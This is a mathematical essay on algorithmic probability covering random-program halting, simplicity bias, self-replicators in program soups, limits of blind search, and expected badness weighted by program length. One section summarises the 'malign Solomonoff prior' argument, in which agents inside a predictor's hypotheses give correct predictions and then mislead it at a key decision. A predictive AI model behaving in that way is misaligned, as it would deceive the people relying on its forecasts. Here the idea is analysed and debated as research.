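The running times need more caution. Soler-Toscano and colleagues ran a sample of 12.3 billion five-state machines for up to 5,000 steps, and only 50 of them halted after step 500. They also fitted an exponential curve to the running times, which put the chance that a halting machine needs more than 500 steps at about 6 × 10^-173. If that estimate were right, a sample of this size would almost certainly contain no such machines, so the estimate must be wrong. One five-state machine is known to run for 47,176,870 steps before it halts. The cutoff has little effect on counts of common strings. But a curve fitted to typical programs predicts the rare long runs poorly, and those runs may matter most if the damage a program does grows with its running time.

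### Random machine code

Programs for ordinary computers are lists of instructions, some of which jump to other places in the list. Langdon and Poli (2006), in *The Halting Probability in von Neumann Architectures*, studied random programs for a small machine called T7, which has one instruction for adding, two for jumping and four for copying. A program halts when it runs past the end of its list. The share of programs that halt falls toward zero as the number of instructions, L, grows, in proportion to 1/√L. Those that halt execute a number of instructions proportional to √L. Poli and Langdon (2006), in *Efficient Markov chain model of machine code program execution and halting*, present a model of this process that fits the measured rates and extends to programs with millions of instructions.

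A rough calculation explains both figures. If jumps land at random places in the list, after about √L instructions a jump is quite likely to land on an instruction the program has already executed, and the program usually starts to loop. By then it has had about √L chances to reach the end, each with a probability of roughly 1/L, so the total probability of reaching the end is about 1/√L.

For a list of a million instructions, this means roughly one program in a thousand halts, after executing only about a thousand instructions. Most instructions in a long random program therefore never run. Langdon and Poli (2008), in *Mapping Non-conventional Extensions of Genetic Programming*, added an explicit stop instruction, and useful programs still became scarce as length increased.

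The share of random programs that halt depends on the machine. Calude and Stay point out in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* that on a prefix-free machine, the share of N-bit strings that are halting programs goes to zero as N grows, because more and more of these strings extend a shorter program that has already halted. If a universal machine does not require programs to mark their own end, at least some fixed share always halts, because some of its programs simulate machines that halt on every input.

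Calude and Stay support the claim in their title with an argument about running times. If an N-bit program halts after t steps, a slightly longer program can run it, count the steps and output t, so t has a description of about N bits. Few numbers far above 2^N have a description that short, so the times at which an N-bit program can halt become very sparse beyond that point. Calude and Stay then show that a program that has run for long enough without halting will probably never halt, assuming that running times follow some computable probability distribution. This is a strong assumption because the longest finite running time among programs of a given length (the busy beaver function) eventually exceeds every computable function of that length.

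More running time usually brings diminishing returns. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) proved that as programs are allowed to run for longer, the chance of finding a shorter program for a given string falls exponentially with the time since the last improvement. Experiments with three simple universal systems were consistent with this result. But their theory also allows for logically deep strings, whose shortest programs take an extremely long time to run.

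### Simple outputs in nature and engineering

Many systems that are not universal computers also turn inputs into outputs, and a weaker form of the coding theorem applies to them. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, start from a map that anyone can compute, such as the rules by which an RNA molecule folds into a shape. One can feed every possible input to the map, list the outputs with their frequencies and give the common ones short codewords, as in the proof of the coding theorem. If the map itself has a short description, a probable output must therefore have one too, and a complex output must be improbable:

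P(x) ≲ 2^(-a K̃(x) - b).

Here K̃(x) is an estimate of the complexity of x, usually obtained from a compression program, and a and b are constants that depend on the map. The bound applies only when the map is nonlinear and has many outputs and many more inputs than outputs. Even then, it can fail in practice if the map often produces strings like the digits of π, which a compression program treats as random.

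The researchers tested the bound on several systems by choosing inputs at random. For RNA molecules of 55 units, half of all inputs produced fewer than 0.1% of the possible shapes. The corresponding figure was 2% for a model of the daily rhythm in cells, 0.6% for a model of financial trading and 3% for a model of plant growth. The common outputs were simple in all four systems. For a random 32 × 32 matrix, more than half of the inputs also produced fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but these common outputs were no simpler than the rest, because a random matrix takes many bits to specify.

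*Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists other systems in which later researchers have found the same bias, including protein structures and deep neural networks. The bound only limits how probable a complex output can be, so a simple output may also be rare. Dingle and colleagues note that complex outputs may still be more probable in total than simple ones, as with the universal prior.

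### Soups of random programs

A program that copies itself is a good test of random search because it can be short but have large effects. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a "soup" with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each. They used BFF, a minimal language in which only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions and programs can overwrite themselves and each other. In each round, the computer pairs programs at random, joins each pair end to end, and runs the result for a limited number of steps. It then cuts the result in half and returns both halves to the soup, without rewarding programs for copying themselves.

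Self-replicating programs took over 40% of 1,000 such soups within 16,000 rounds. When the researchers stopped after 128 rounds, self-replicators had taken over only 3 soups out of 1,000. Turning off random mutations didn't prevent takeovers. The researchers concluded that self-replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other, and seldom because one happens to be present at the start.

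*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes two of the same researchers, revised that conclusion. The earlier experiments could detect a self-replicator only after it had spread through the soup. The new ones tested each program directly by running it next to random data for five generations in several separate trials and checking whether the copies agreed. This made it possible to compare the soup with plain random sampling.

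| Method | Programs tested per self-replicator found |
|---|---|
| Random bytes | 29 million |
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one helpful extra byte value among the instructions | 94,000 |

When the sampling favors instructions, drawing programs at random produces self-replicators faster than letting programs interact does. Self-replicators still need to interact with other programs to spread through the population.

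The new figures roughly fit the old experiment. A thousand soups start with 131 million programs in total, so if one program in 29 million is a self-replicator, they should include four or five. When the 2024 team planted one self-replicator in a soup, it took over within 128 rounds 22% of the time. A thousand soups should therefore produce about one early takeover from the initial programs alone, and a few more from self-replicators that arise in the first 128 rounds. The two papers used different dialects of BFF, so this comparison only checks the order of magnitude.

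One in 29 million is about 2^-25, far higher than the 2^-512 chance of drawing any particular 64-byte program, because most of the bytes don't affect whether the program copies itself. Knierim and colleagues mention one copying loop that has only four bytes and could start at any of 61 places on the tape. If nothing else mattered, that loop would turn up about once in 70 million programs.

In some other languages a self-replicator needs to be longer. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, and the shortest self-replicator they could write was 60 bytes long. In a variant of SUBLEQ, it was 25 bytes. Both kinds of soup stayed random through billions of executions. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, a random program would have a 1 in 2^200 chance of replicating itself. A version of Forth, however, has a one-byte self-replicator, and self-replicators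 took over almost all of its soups within 1,000 rounds.

### How far blind search can reach

Suppose that a program has some harmful or interesting effect whenever it contains a particular core of L bits in the right place, whatever the rest of it consists of. A random program has that core with probability 2^-L. Among N random programs, the expected number with the core is

N × 2^-L,

and the chance of finding at least one can't be higher than this. The search has a reasonable chance of success only if L is no greater than about log2 N. Twice as many draws therefore extend its reach by a single bit.

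| Random draws | Longest core one would expect to find once |
|---|---|
| 29 million | 25 bits |
| 10^20 | 66 bits |
| 10^50 | 166 bits |
| 10^100 | 332 bits |
| 10^1000 | 3,322 bits |

A computer that drew 10^32 programs a second would need more than twice the present age of the universe to draw 10^50. In that many draws, it would probably find a given core of 166 bits, or about 21 bytes. Its chance would be about one in 16 billion for a 200-bit core and about one in 10^251 for a 1,000-bit core.

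If many different cores would work, their probabilities must be added together. A million alternatives of equal length extend the search's reach by about 20 bits. This makes it hard to turn the search bound into a forecast. The same difficulty arose with the probability of a class of outcomes. The shortest self-replicator anyone has written gives some idea of how rare self-replicators are, but there may be others that nobody has thought of.

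### Harmful programs run by accident

In *Computation Hazards* (2012), an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, Alex Altair argues that a large enough computation could do great harm merely by running so many programs. His main example is a program that simulates people in enough detail that they are conscious and can suffer. A large computation might create millions of these people and delete them after using them. Large computations tend to run many different algorithms, and many algorithms are harmful in this way, so a larger computation is more likely to run one.

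Prediction with the universal prior is the extreme case because, taken literally, it involves running every program. Altair also imagines a supercomputer that tests itself on a game by trying all possible strategies. If the rules are rich enough to imitate any computer, the test would eventually simulate every algorithm. He accepts that a harmful program must have some minimum complexity, and that no eight-bit program could be harmful.

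One commenter replied that blind search would never come close to finding a sentient program. He said that a standard chessboard has room for only trivial computers, and that on a board large enough for anything more, an exhaustive search would not run any one strategy for long enough. He doubted that brute force could run 10^1000 programs even if we turned the whole galaxy into a computer. By the search bound, running 10^1000 programs would reach cores of 3,322 bits, so his objection is decisive if the smallest program that can suffer needs, for example, 10,000 bits. Altair answered that he had no idea how small such a program could be, but he agreed that computations that run most algorithms are unrealistic and mainly of philosophical interest.

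The commenter also claimed that such a search would never reach Turing machines with seven states. This is true only if the search must wait for every machine that eventually halts, because some run for an extremely long time. There are about 5 × 10^20 seven-state machines, so 10^50 brief runs could cover them all many times over. A simulated mind could suffer before its program halted, or in a program that never halts, as Altair pointed out.

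A program's length is a poor measure of what it can do. The same commenter conceded that one cannot dismiss small machines that run for a very long time, and that any accidental hazard worth worrying about probably takes this form. His example was a program that runs Conway's Game of Life until the board is empty. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die according to how many live neighbors they have. Its rules fit into a few bytes, but a large board can contain working computers. Such a short program need not contain a description of a mind, because a mind might develop during the run.

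But long runs use up the computation that the search needs for new draws. If each program runs for T steps and the whole search has 10^50 steps available, it can draw only 10^50/T programs. The length of the core it can reach is then limited by

L + log2 T ≤ 166.

With runs of 10^20 steps it can expect to find a core of about 100 bits, and with runs of 10^40 steps one of only 33 bits. Giving shorter programs more of the time leads to much the same trade-off. An accidental hazard therefore has to be both short and fairly quick. We don't know whether any such program exists, but a simple world in which minds first have to evolve seems unlikely to be quick, because evolution on Earth took billions of years to produce them. Such a world would never develop in a search that stops every program after 500 steps, as the experiment with five-state machines did.

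Another commenter doubted that running a simulation does any harm. If the simulated people already exist in a larger multiverse, simulating them might be more like looking at them through a window than creating them. The search bound has no bearing on whether they already exist. But even if simulation does create people, there is little reason to expect a blind search to do so by accident.

### Selection

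The search bound assumes that each draw is independent of the previous ones. Evolution and most deliberate searches keep what has worked and change it a little, and can get much further than independent draws.

Suppose a core of 1,000 bits consists of 100 pieces of ten bits each, and the search detects each correct piece when it draws it. Finding one piece takes about 1,000 draws on average, so finding them all takes about 100,000. Blind search for the whole core would take about 10^301 draws. This speedup requires each piece to be measurably useful without the others. If nothing works until all 1,000 bits are in place, selection has no partial progress to preserve, and the search takes about as long as a blind one.

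Evolutionary programs produce a sample of algorithms that is far from random after many generations, because each generation descends from the algorithms that scored well. Altair nevertheless lists them among the computations that might act as a random sample of all algorithms, because they don't examine an algorithm until they have run it. If suffering helps simulated creatures avoid damage, selection can favor the capacity for it, however rare that capacity is in random programs.

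Self-replication can start this process without anyone setting a goal. Random sampling can find the first self-replicator in BFF, but once the copies compete for space, those that copy themselves more reliably displace the others. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw the programs in their soups keep changing and grow more complex after the first takeover. The computer scientist John Koza had earlier found self-replicating Lisp programs by random search and then evolved them further, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025).

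Evolution selects from variation that arises by chance, and simple forms arise more often. *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly* (2026) simulated structures that assemble themselves from smaller parts and found much the same distribution of symmetries as in real protein complexes. The paper's explanation is that symmetrical structures take less information to assemble, so an evolutionary search finds them sooner. If this is right, symmetry may be common in proteins even where it brings no advantage.

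A task can select for harmful programs too. Altair gives the example of a predictor asked how a certain engineer would respond to a contract. The easiest way to answer might be to simulate the engineer's mind, perhaps in enough detail to create a second person. The predictor would do this because it makes the answer more accurate, however rare such simulations are among random programs. He suggests testing each program first and running only those that are certainly not people, an idea he takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Such a test is easy to write for programs that square numbers, but it seems extremely difficult to write in general, and it might itself have to simulate a person to make the comparison. The critical commenter agreed that intentional simulations were the more interesting problem.

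### Simple worlds that contain agents

Anyone who uses the universal prior itself does not need to search for short programs, because the prior already gives each one a weight. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that this exposes the prior's predictions to manipulation. Mark Xu sets out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

Suppose someone uses the universal prior to predict the next entry in a record and will act on the prediction. Every program that has reproduced the record so far contributes to the prediction in proportion to its weight. One such program simulates our universe and reads the record from the right place. Another simulates a different universe with simple laws, where intelligent beings evolve, and outputs whatever appears at a fixed spot there. The beings might work out that their universe is simple enough to have a noticeable weight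 in the prior, and that a short program would read its output from a spot they control. They could then simulate our universe and write the correct record at that spot until an important decision depended on the next entry, when they could write whatever served their goals.

The prior does not depend on running time, so it does not matter that this program has to run through the entire history of a civilization. Xu guesses that such a program could be very short, at about 16 bytes: 6 for the rules of the Game of Life, 8 for a starting pattern from which intelligent life develops, and 2 for where to read the output. He regards anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes as reasonable, which makes the search bound uncertain in practice. A core of 16 bytes, or 128 bits, would turn up about 300 billion times in 10^50 draws, but one of 1,000 bytes would never turn up. The 8 bytes for the starting pattern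 are the weakest part of the estimate, since nobody has shown that any pattern that small leads to intelligent life.

Among programs that have matched the record equally well, only length affects their relative weight. If the manipulated and honest programs differ by 30 bits, the shorter one has about a billion times the weight of the other. The laws of our universe may well be short, but the honest program must also specify where in the universe to find the record, which could take many bits. The beings can save some of those bits by concentrating on the records most worth influencing. Xu supposes that they care about only one universe in a million to a billion, namely those whose reference machine gives the beings' own universe a short program, and about only one decision in a thousand. That would save 30 to 40 bits. Nobody can estimate the two programs' lengths to within 40 bits, so it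 is unclear whether this saving would make the manipulated program shorter than the honest one.

Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then starts to mislead need not be longer than one that goes on predicting correctly, because the beings decide for themselves when to switch, so the program contains no instruction to do it. He also doesn't expect the efforts of different civilizations to cancel out, because weight falls so quickly with program length that those in the simplest universe where anyone cares about a given decision may have most of the influence over it. He takes more seriously the objection that the beings would need enormous computing power to simulate other universes accurately, and might prefer to use it for something else.

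The argument remains in dispute. The writer nostalgebraist questioned it in 2024, and Cole Wyeth reconsidered his view of it in 2025, both in posts collected on LessWrong's page *Malign Prior Arguments*. Charlie Steiner accepts that the prior is malign but denies that this matters much. David Matolcsi holds that the argument is a special case of a simpler one. If he is right, changing the prior would not remove the problem, because anyone who thinks it fairly likely that they live in a simulation has some reason to fear that whoever runs it will interfere.

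The computation needed to run the programs seems the best reason to doubt that the argument applies to any predictor we could build. A real predictor has to limit how long its programs run, and any practical limit would exclude universes in which intelligent life must first evolve. The commenter who criticized Altair made the same point about approximations in general, which are feasible because they avoid short programs that run for a very long time. A predictor that could work out what happens in a universe where life must evolve, without simulating it step by step, would not have this protection, and neither would the ideal prior, which includes every program however long it runs.

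## How weight by length trades off against badness

An n-bit program has a weight of 2^-n, but there are many more long programs than short ones, so the total weight of all programs of a given length falls much more slowly with length than the weight of each program. Long programs can therefore matter to expected value even if their outcomes aren't exponentially bad. Whether expected badness is finite depends on how many programs of each length are bad, as well as on how bad they are.

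### The weight of a length class

The total weight of programs of length n is the number of valid programs of that length times 2^-n. Since there are 2^n strings of n bits, this is also the share of n-bit strings that are valid programs. Calude and Stay pointed out that this share tends to zero on a prefix-free machine, but it does so slowly.

A valid program has to mark its own end, and one way is to begin with its length. The number 1,000 has ten binary digits, so encoding it takes 20 bits if an extra bit after each digit indicates whether another digit follows. Suppose the machine prints the remaining 980 bits, whatever they are. There are then 2^980 such programs, each with a weight of 2^-1000, and their total weight is 2^-20, or about one in a million. The total weight depends on the number of bits needed to encode the length, which is far smaller than the length itself.

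The cheapest way to state n is the shortest program that outputs the number n, which has K(n) bits. That leaves n − K(n) bits free, so the class should weigh about 2^-K(n). The mathematician Robert Solovay proved in an unpublished manuscript of 1975 that this is right for every optimal prefix-free machine, meaning one on which no outcome's shortest program is more than a constant longer than on any other prefix-free machine. Tadaki (2010), in *Properties of Optimal Prefix-Free Machines as Instantaneous Codes*, states the theorem as follows. The number of valid programs with at most n bits is

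2^(n − K(n)),

up to a constant factor that depends on the machine but not on n.

Domination proves that the length class for n cannot weigh much more than 2^-K(n). A machine can run a program and then output the program's length instead of its result. The chance that this machine outputs n is the weight of the length class. The universal prior of n is at least a positive constant times this chance, and by the coding theorem it is about 2^-K(n).

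A single class may weigh much less. In *Universal recursively enumerable sets of strings*, Calude, Nies and colleagues (2011) describe a universal machine that adds a 0 to every program of odd length, so the odd-length classes are empty. They prove that the theorem holds if we group a few neighboring lengths. For some c that depends on the machine, the number of programs with between n and n + c bits is 2^(n − K(n)), again up to a constant factor.

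To see how fast 2^-K(n) falls, we need an upper limit on K(n). *Kolmogorov complexity and Solovay functions* (2009) contains a convenient test. If f is computable, then K(n) is at most f(n) plus a constant exactly when the sum of 2^-f(n) over all n is finite. The function log2 n + 2 log2 log2 n passes the test, so averaged over neighboring lengths, the weight of a length class is at least a constant times

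1 / (n (log2 n)²).

The function log2 n fails, because the sum of 1/n is infinite. The table ignores the constant.

| Length in bits | Weight of one program | Lower bound for the whole class |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^-3 | 9 × 10^-3 |
| 100 | 8 × 10^-31 | 2 × 10^-4 |
| 1,000 | 10^-301 | 10^-5 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^-301,030 | 3 × 10^-9 |

Increasing the length from 1,000 to 2,000 bits divides a program's weight by 2^1000 but divides the bound for the class by only about 2.4.

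Some classes are far heavier than the bound. A typical number with a hundred digits takes more than 300 bits to write down, but 10^100 might take only 40, in which case the programs of about 10^100 bits have a total weight of roughly one in a trillion. Such lengths make the tail of the distribution extremely heavy. In *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity*, Andreev (2017) considers the smallest N for which all numbers above N have a combined universal probability below 2^-k. This N grows faster than any computable function of k, so the chance that a random program is longer than N bits falls more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero.

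### Why the weight of each program has to fall exponentially

Weight has to fall as programs get longer, because the probabilities of infinitely many programs can't add up to more than 1. A commenter on Lucius Bushnaq's LessWrong question *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* argues that it must fall at least exponentially, because the number of programs grows exponentially with length. On this view, the universal prior penalizes length as little as possible.

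Solovay's theorem makes the argument more exact by giving the number of programs of up to n bits, which is about 2^(n − K(n)). Under any distribution, the average probability of these programs is therefore at most about 2^-n × 2^K(n), and 2^K(n) is at most a constant times n (log2 n)². So on average, any other distribution can exceed the universal prior's 2^-n by at most this factor, which is tiny compared with 2^n.

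The same holds if we count outcomes instead of programs. If each outcome x has probability 2^(-K(x)), the total is below 1. But a result in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability* (Tadaki, 2008) implies that the total is infinite if we weaken the exponent even slightly, to -0.99 K(x).

The counting argument doesn't rule out a steeper fall, such as 4^-n per program. It also doesn't limit the probability of any particular long program, since a machine can give a chosen catastrophe a one-bit code. The argument applies only if programs can be arbitrarily long. If none could exceed a million bits, we could make them all equally likely, or even favor the longest.

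For these reasons, the counting argument is a weak defense of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. Sterkenburg reaches a similar conclusion in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016). He restates the usual argument from the universal prior to the razor in Bayesian terms and finds that it cannot justify the razor. In his view, Solomonoff's method is distinctive because it assumes effectiveness, roughly that we can restrict ourselves to predictions an algorithm can compute or at least approximate.

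### Whether the prior counts simplicity twice

Bushnaq's own question is about dead code, which is code that the machine never executes. If a 1,000-bit program outputs x1, adding dead code can turn it into nearly 2^1000 different 2,000-bit programs with the same output. The shortest program for another output, x2, is 2,000 bits long, which leaves no room for dead code at that length. So x1 is vastly more common than x2 among 2,000-bit programs, even before the prior gives shorter programs more weight. Bushnaq wondered whether the prior counts simplicity twice. He also asked whether giving equal weight to all programs up to some enormous length, such as 10^90 bytes, would make any practical difference.

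One commenter showed by calculation that nothing is counted twice. If it takes 20 bits to mark off the dead code, x1 has 2^980 padded programs of 2,000 bits, each with a weight of 2^-2000, for a total of 2^-1020. The original program weighs 2^-1000, so the padded ones raise the probability of x1 by only about one part in a million. Another commenter pointed out that we can also pad the program for x2, which leaves the ratio between the two outputs' probabilities at about 2^1000.

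The coin flips show why the two effects are the same. The machine stops reading at the end of the 1,000-bit program, but suppose we keep flipping until we have 2,000 bits. Of the 2^2000 possible results, 2^1000 begin with this program, a share of 2^-1000. So a short program's weight already counts all the ways to continue it, and dead code writes some of those continuations into the program.

Whether equal weights would work as well depends on the machine. Tadaki's 2010 paper constructs an optimal machine on which they do. Each program first computes an output and a total length, and the machine then reads filler until it reaches that length. If we choose uniformly at random among all programs of up to n bits, and n is large enough, the chance of getting x is at least a constant times 2^-K(x). On a machine like this, Bushnaq is right that simple outcomes are favored even without an explicit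 penalty for length.

But other universal machines leave almost no room for padding. Calude and colleagues mention one on which every outcome x has exactly one program of each length from K(x) upward. Under the usual weights, its probability is

2^-K(x) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...) = 2 × 2^-K(x),

so simple outcomes are favored as strongly as ever. If we instead give equal weight to all programs of up to a million bits, the preference almost disappears. An outcome with a complexity of 100 bits has 999,901 programs and one with a complexity of 1,100 bits has 998,901, so they are almost equally likely, although the universal prior makes the simpler one 2^1000 times more probable. Equal weights therefore work only where the programming language allows plenty of dead code.

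The coding theorem limits the effect of extra programs for finite outputs, but perhaps not for physical laws. Lang, in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, suggests that a law might leave open exponentially many choices that don't affect its predictions. The choice of coordinate system may be an example in our universe. Random code would then produce that law more often than the length of its shortest description suggests.

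### The mean length of a random program

The mean length of a coin-flip program is infinite. It is the sum over n of n times the total weight of programs of length n. Averaged over neighboring lengths, that weight is at least a constant times 1/(n (log2 n)²), so the terms of the sum are at least a constant times 1/(log2 n)². This is eventually larger than 1/n, whose sum diverges. If the weights were close to 2^-n, the mean would be about 2 bits.

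Another proof uses entropy and doesn't need Solovay's theorem. It also shows that the mean stays infinite if we count each outcome only at the length of its shortest program. Begin with the distribution

Q(n) = C / (n (log2 n)²), for n = 2, 3, 4, ...,

where C makes the probabilities add up to 1. The entropy of Q is the sum of Q(n) × log2(1/Q(n)), and no prefix-free code can use fewer bits than this on average when the messages follow Q. Here log2(1/Q(n)) is larger than log2 n, so each term of the entropy is larger than C/(n log2 n). The sum of 1/(n log2 n) grows like log log n, which is very slow but has no limit. The entropy of Q is therefore infinite.

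*Information vs Dimension* (2024) sets out the two facts that complete the proof. The shortest programs for the numbers form a prefix-free code, so the average of K(n) under Q is at least the entropy of Q, which is infinite. And the universal prior dominates Q, as it dominates every computable distribution. If m(n) is at least 2^-c × Q(n), then

Σ m(n) × K(n) ≥ 2^-c × Σ Q(n) × K(n) = ∞.

Every program that outputs n has at least K(n) bits, so the mean length of all programs is infinite too.

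Since the total weight is finite, 99% of it belongs to programs below some finite length. The remaining 1% is enough to make the mean length infinite, but it doesn't make a typical program long.

Tadaki's 2008 paper proves the much stronger result that the mean of f over random programs is infinite for any computable function f of length that tends to infinity, even one that grows as slowly as log log n rounded up. The mean is still infinite if we count only programs whose outputs belong to a given infinite set, as long as an algorithm can list the set's members.

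Suppose, for contradiction, that the sum of f(|p|) × 2^-|p| over these programs is a finite number d. For each x in A, add up f(|p|) × 2^-|p| over the programs that output x, divide by d, and call the result q(x). The values of q(x) add up to 1, and we can approximate them from below by running programs, so the universal prior must dominate them, meaning that there is a constant c such that q(x) never exceeds c × m(x). But A is infinite, so it contains an outcome x so complex that f(|p|) is greater than c × d for every program p that produces it. For that outcome, q(x) exceeds c × m(x), which is a contradiction.

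Other ways of drawing programs can have a finite mean. We could choose a length at random and then flip a coin that many times, but the mean would be finite only if we made long programs rare in advance. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) considers this procedure, which gives an n-bit program a probability of 2^-n times the chance of choosing n. The total for all halting programs is then less than Ω whichever distribution of lengths we use, so the paper disputes that Ω is the probability that a random program halts. The objection is correct for this procedure, but the universal prior uses a different one, in which the machine keeps reading flips until the program ends.

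### Adding up badness by length

Dead code makes a program longer without making its outcome worse, so to relate badness to length, we should count each outcome once, at the length of its shortest program. By the coding theorem, this changes expected badness by at most a constant factor. It barely affects the weights of the length classes either, because the number of outcomes with a complexity within a few bits of n is also about 2^(n − K(n)). The proof by Calude and colleagues relies on this fact.

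Let B(n) be the badness of a bad outcome whose shortest program has n bits. Expected badness is then, up to a constant factor,

Σ (number of bad programs of length n) × 2^-n × B(n), over all n,

where only shortest programs count. Suppose first that exactly one program of each length is bad. If there are k of them instead, the totals in the middle column of the table are k times as large. The last column assumes that a fixed share of every length class is bad, which might be a half or one in a billion.

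| Badness B(n) | One bad program per length | Fixed share of every class |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (1) | 1 | finite |
| n | 2 | infinite |
| 2^(n/2) | 2.41 | infinite |
| 2^n | infinite | infinite |
| Busy beaver function of n | infinite | infinite |

With one bad program per length, badness has to double with each added bit for the sum to diverge. At that rate, every length contributes exactly 1. If badness grows like the busy beaver function, the contributions increase without limit.

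If bad programs make up a fixed share of each length class, the sum diverges even when badness grows only linearly with length, because it equals that share multiplied by the mean program length, which is infinite. Tadaki's theorem extends this to any computable badness that tends to infinity, including log log n. The share can be arbitrarily small. For example, if a program is bad whenever it begins with a particular 1,000-bit core, bad programs make up about 2^-1000 of each class, but an infinite sum multiplied by 2^-1000 is still infinite.

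In a case between these two, there are 2^(an) bad programs of length n, where a is between 0 and 1, and each has a badness of 2^(bn). Each length contributes 2^((a + b − 1)n), so expected badness is finite only if a + b is less than 1. We can think of a as the fraction of a bad program's bits that can change while the program stays bad. If that fraction is one half, the sum diverges if badness grows at least as fast as 2^(n/2).

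The size of the finite entries depends on the reference machine. A change of up to c bits in complexity can change them by a factor of up to 2^c. Kolmogorov guessed that reasonable machines would differ by hundreds of bits. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, suggest 10,000 to 100,000 bits, a rough figure based on the length of an interpreter for one programming language written in another. They quote Levin's warning that when complexity appears in an exponent, as it does here, only a difference of some tens of bits is acceptable in practice. We therefore learn very little from a finite expected badness of 2.41 unless we know which machine it refers to.

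### Where the power law comes from

If only a few programs of each length are bad and their badness grows exponentially, the chance of an outcome worse than x follows a power law. Suppose there are k bad programs of each length, with a badness of 2^(bn). Their badness exceeds x only if n is greater than

N = (log2 x)/b.

The bad programs longer than N bits have a total weight of k × (2^-(N+1) + 2^-(N+2) + ...), which is k × 2^-N. Substituting for N gives

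chance that badness exceeds x ≈ k × x^(-1/b).

Program lengths are whole numbers, so the true chance falls in steps and may differ from this formula by a factor of up to 2.

An outcome 100 times as bad is 10,000 times less likely if b is 1/2, 100 times less likely if b is 1, and only 10 times less likely if b is 2. When b is 1, the fall in probability just offsets the growth in badness.

The mean is the sum of k × 2^-n × 2^(bn) over all lengths n. Each term of this geometric series is 2^(b − 1) times the previous one, so the sum is finite only if b is less than 1. It then equals k/(2^(1 − b) − 1).

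| b | Chance of badness above x | Expected badness for k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | x^-2 | 2.41 |
| 0.9 | x^-1.11 | 13.9 |
| 0.99 | x^-1.01 | 144 |
| 1 | x^-1 | infinite |
| 2 | x^-0.5 | infinite |

Expected badness rises steeply as b approaches 1, so a small error in b could turn a modest expected loss into an infinite one. Unlike the totals, b doesn't depend on the reference machine. Switching machines changes every length by a bounded number of bits, which multiplies badness and probability by bounded factors, so b stays the same.

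The tail is much heavier when a fixed share of every class is bad. Even if badness just equals n, the chance that it exceeds x is at least a constant divided by log x. Raising x from a million to a trillion only halves this bound.

### Which case fits real bad outcomes

The sparse case, with a few bad programs per length, fits the worst outcomes. At each length, at least one program has the worst outcome, and most others come nowhere near it. Counting only these worst programs gives a lower bound on expected badness. If their badness at least doubles with each added bit of length, the whole sum diverges, even if all the other programs are harmless.

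Kinds of bad outcome fit the fixed-share case much better. Worlds containing suffering, for example, have a fixed share of every sufficiently long class if a short piece of code sets them up and the rest of the program only fills in the details. Statisticians also count the whole kind instead of a single member. Bauwens and colleagues explain that an observer who notices a striking event of complexity n should multiply its probability by about 2^n, because roughly that many events are at least as simple and could have seemed just as striking. For a catastrophe, the correction should count only the events that are also catastrophes.

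Tadaki's theorem also shows that the sparse case is hard to satisfy. Suppose an algorithm can list infinitely many bad outcomes, and at most k of them have any given complexity. The sum of K(x) × 2^-K(x) over the list would then be at most 2k. But a version of the theorem for shortest programs requires this sum to be infinite. So if there are infinitely many bad outcomes and at most k at each complexity, no algorithm can list infinitely many of them. The record-holders meet this condition, because finding the worst program of each length generally requires knowing which programs halt. It is much less plausible that suffering in general meets it.

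A single bad world is enough to produce a list of increasingly bad outcomes. A program can contain a description of that world and a shorter program that computes some number n, and then output n copies of the world. Since the description has a fixed length, the probability of n copies is at least a constant times 1/(n (log2 n)²). If n copies are n times as bad as one, they contribute at least a constant times 1/(log2 n)² to expected badness, and the sum of these contributions over all n is infinite. Peter de Blanc's theorem on unbounded utilities covers far more cases than copies of one world.

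This argument depends on two assumptions that one can reasonably deny. The first is that a second identical copy of a suffering creature is as bad as the first copy. We could avoid this assumption by making each world slightly different, which would require a slightly longer program. The second, that badness has no upper limit, is harder to avoid. If badness is unlimited, the same calculation usually works for good outcomes too, so the total expected value may combine an infinite gain with an infinite loss and be undefined.

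Most catastrophes people worry about have a maximum badness. If a disaster can at worst kill everyone alive today, its expected badness can't exceed the badness of that outcome, even if a fixed share of the programs in every length class lead to it. The remaining question is how much of that finite total comes from the rare worst cases.

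## When rare worst outcomes make up most of a finite expected loss

An expected loss can be finite and still come mainly from outcomes that almost never happen. Suppose a disaster usually kills 100 people but has one chance in a thousand of killing a million. The expected number of deaths is about 1,100, and 1,000 of those come from the rare case. A plan for only the usual case would leave out about nine-tenths of the expected loss.

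In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Tobias Baumann proposes a way to measure how much the worst outcomes contribute to expected future suffering. The method is to rank all possible futures by how much suffering they contain, then calculate what fraction of total expected suffering comes from the worst 1%, 5% or 10% by probability. He suggests that the worst outcomes might count as dominant if the worst 1% of futures contribute more than half of expected suffering, or the worst 5% more than 80%, though he admits that such thresholds are arbitrary.

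### The share of the worst outcomes

Baumann's measure is easy to compute for the power law that arises when a fixed number of programs of each length n are bad, with a badness of 2^(bn) and b less than 1. Those longer than N bits have a fraction q = 2^-N of the bad programs' total weight. Each length contributes 2^-(1 − b) times as much expected badness as the previous one, so these longer programs contribute a fraction 2^-(1 − b)N of the total. The worst fraction q of bad outcomes therefore has a share of

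q^(1 − b).

If b is 1/2, the worst 1% account for 10% of expected badness. Their share is about 22% if b is 2/3 and about 66% if b is 10/11, and it passes 50% when b is about 0.85.

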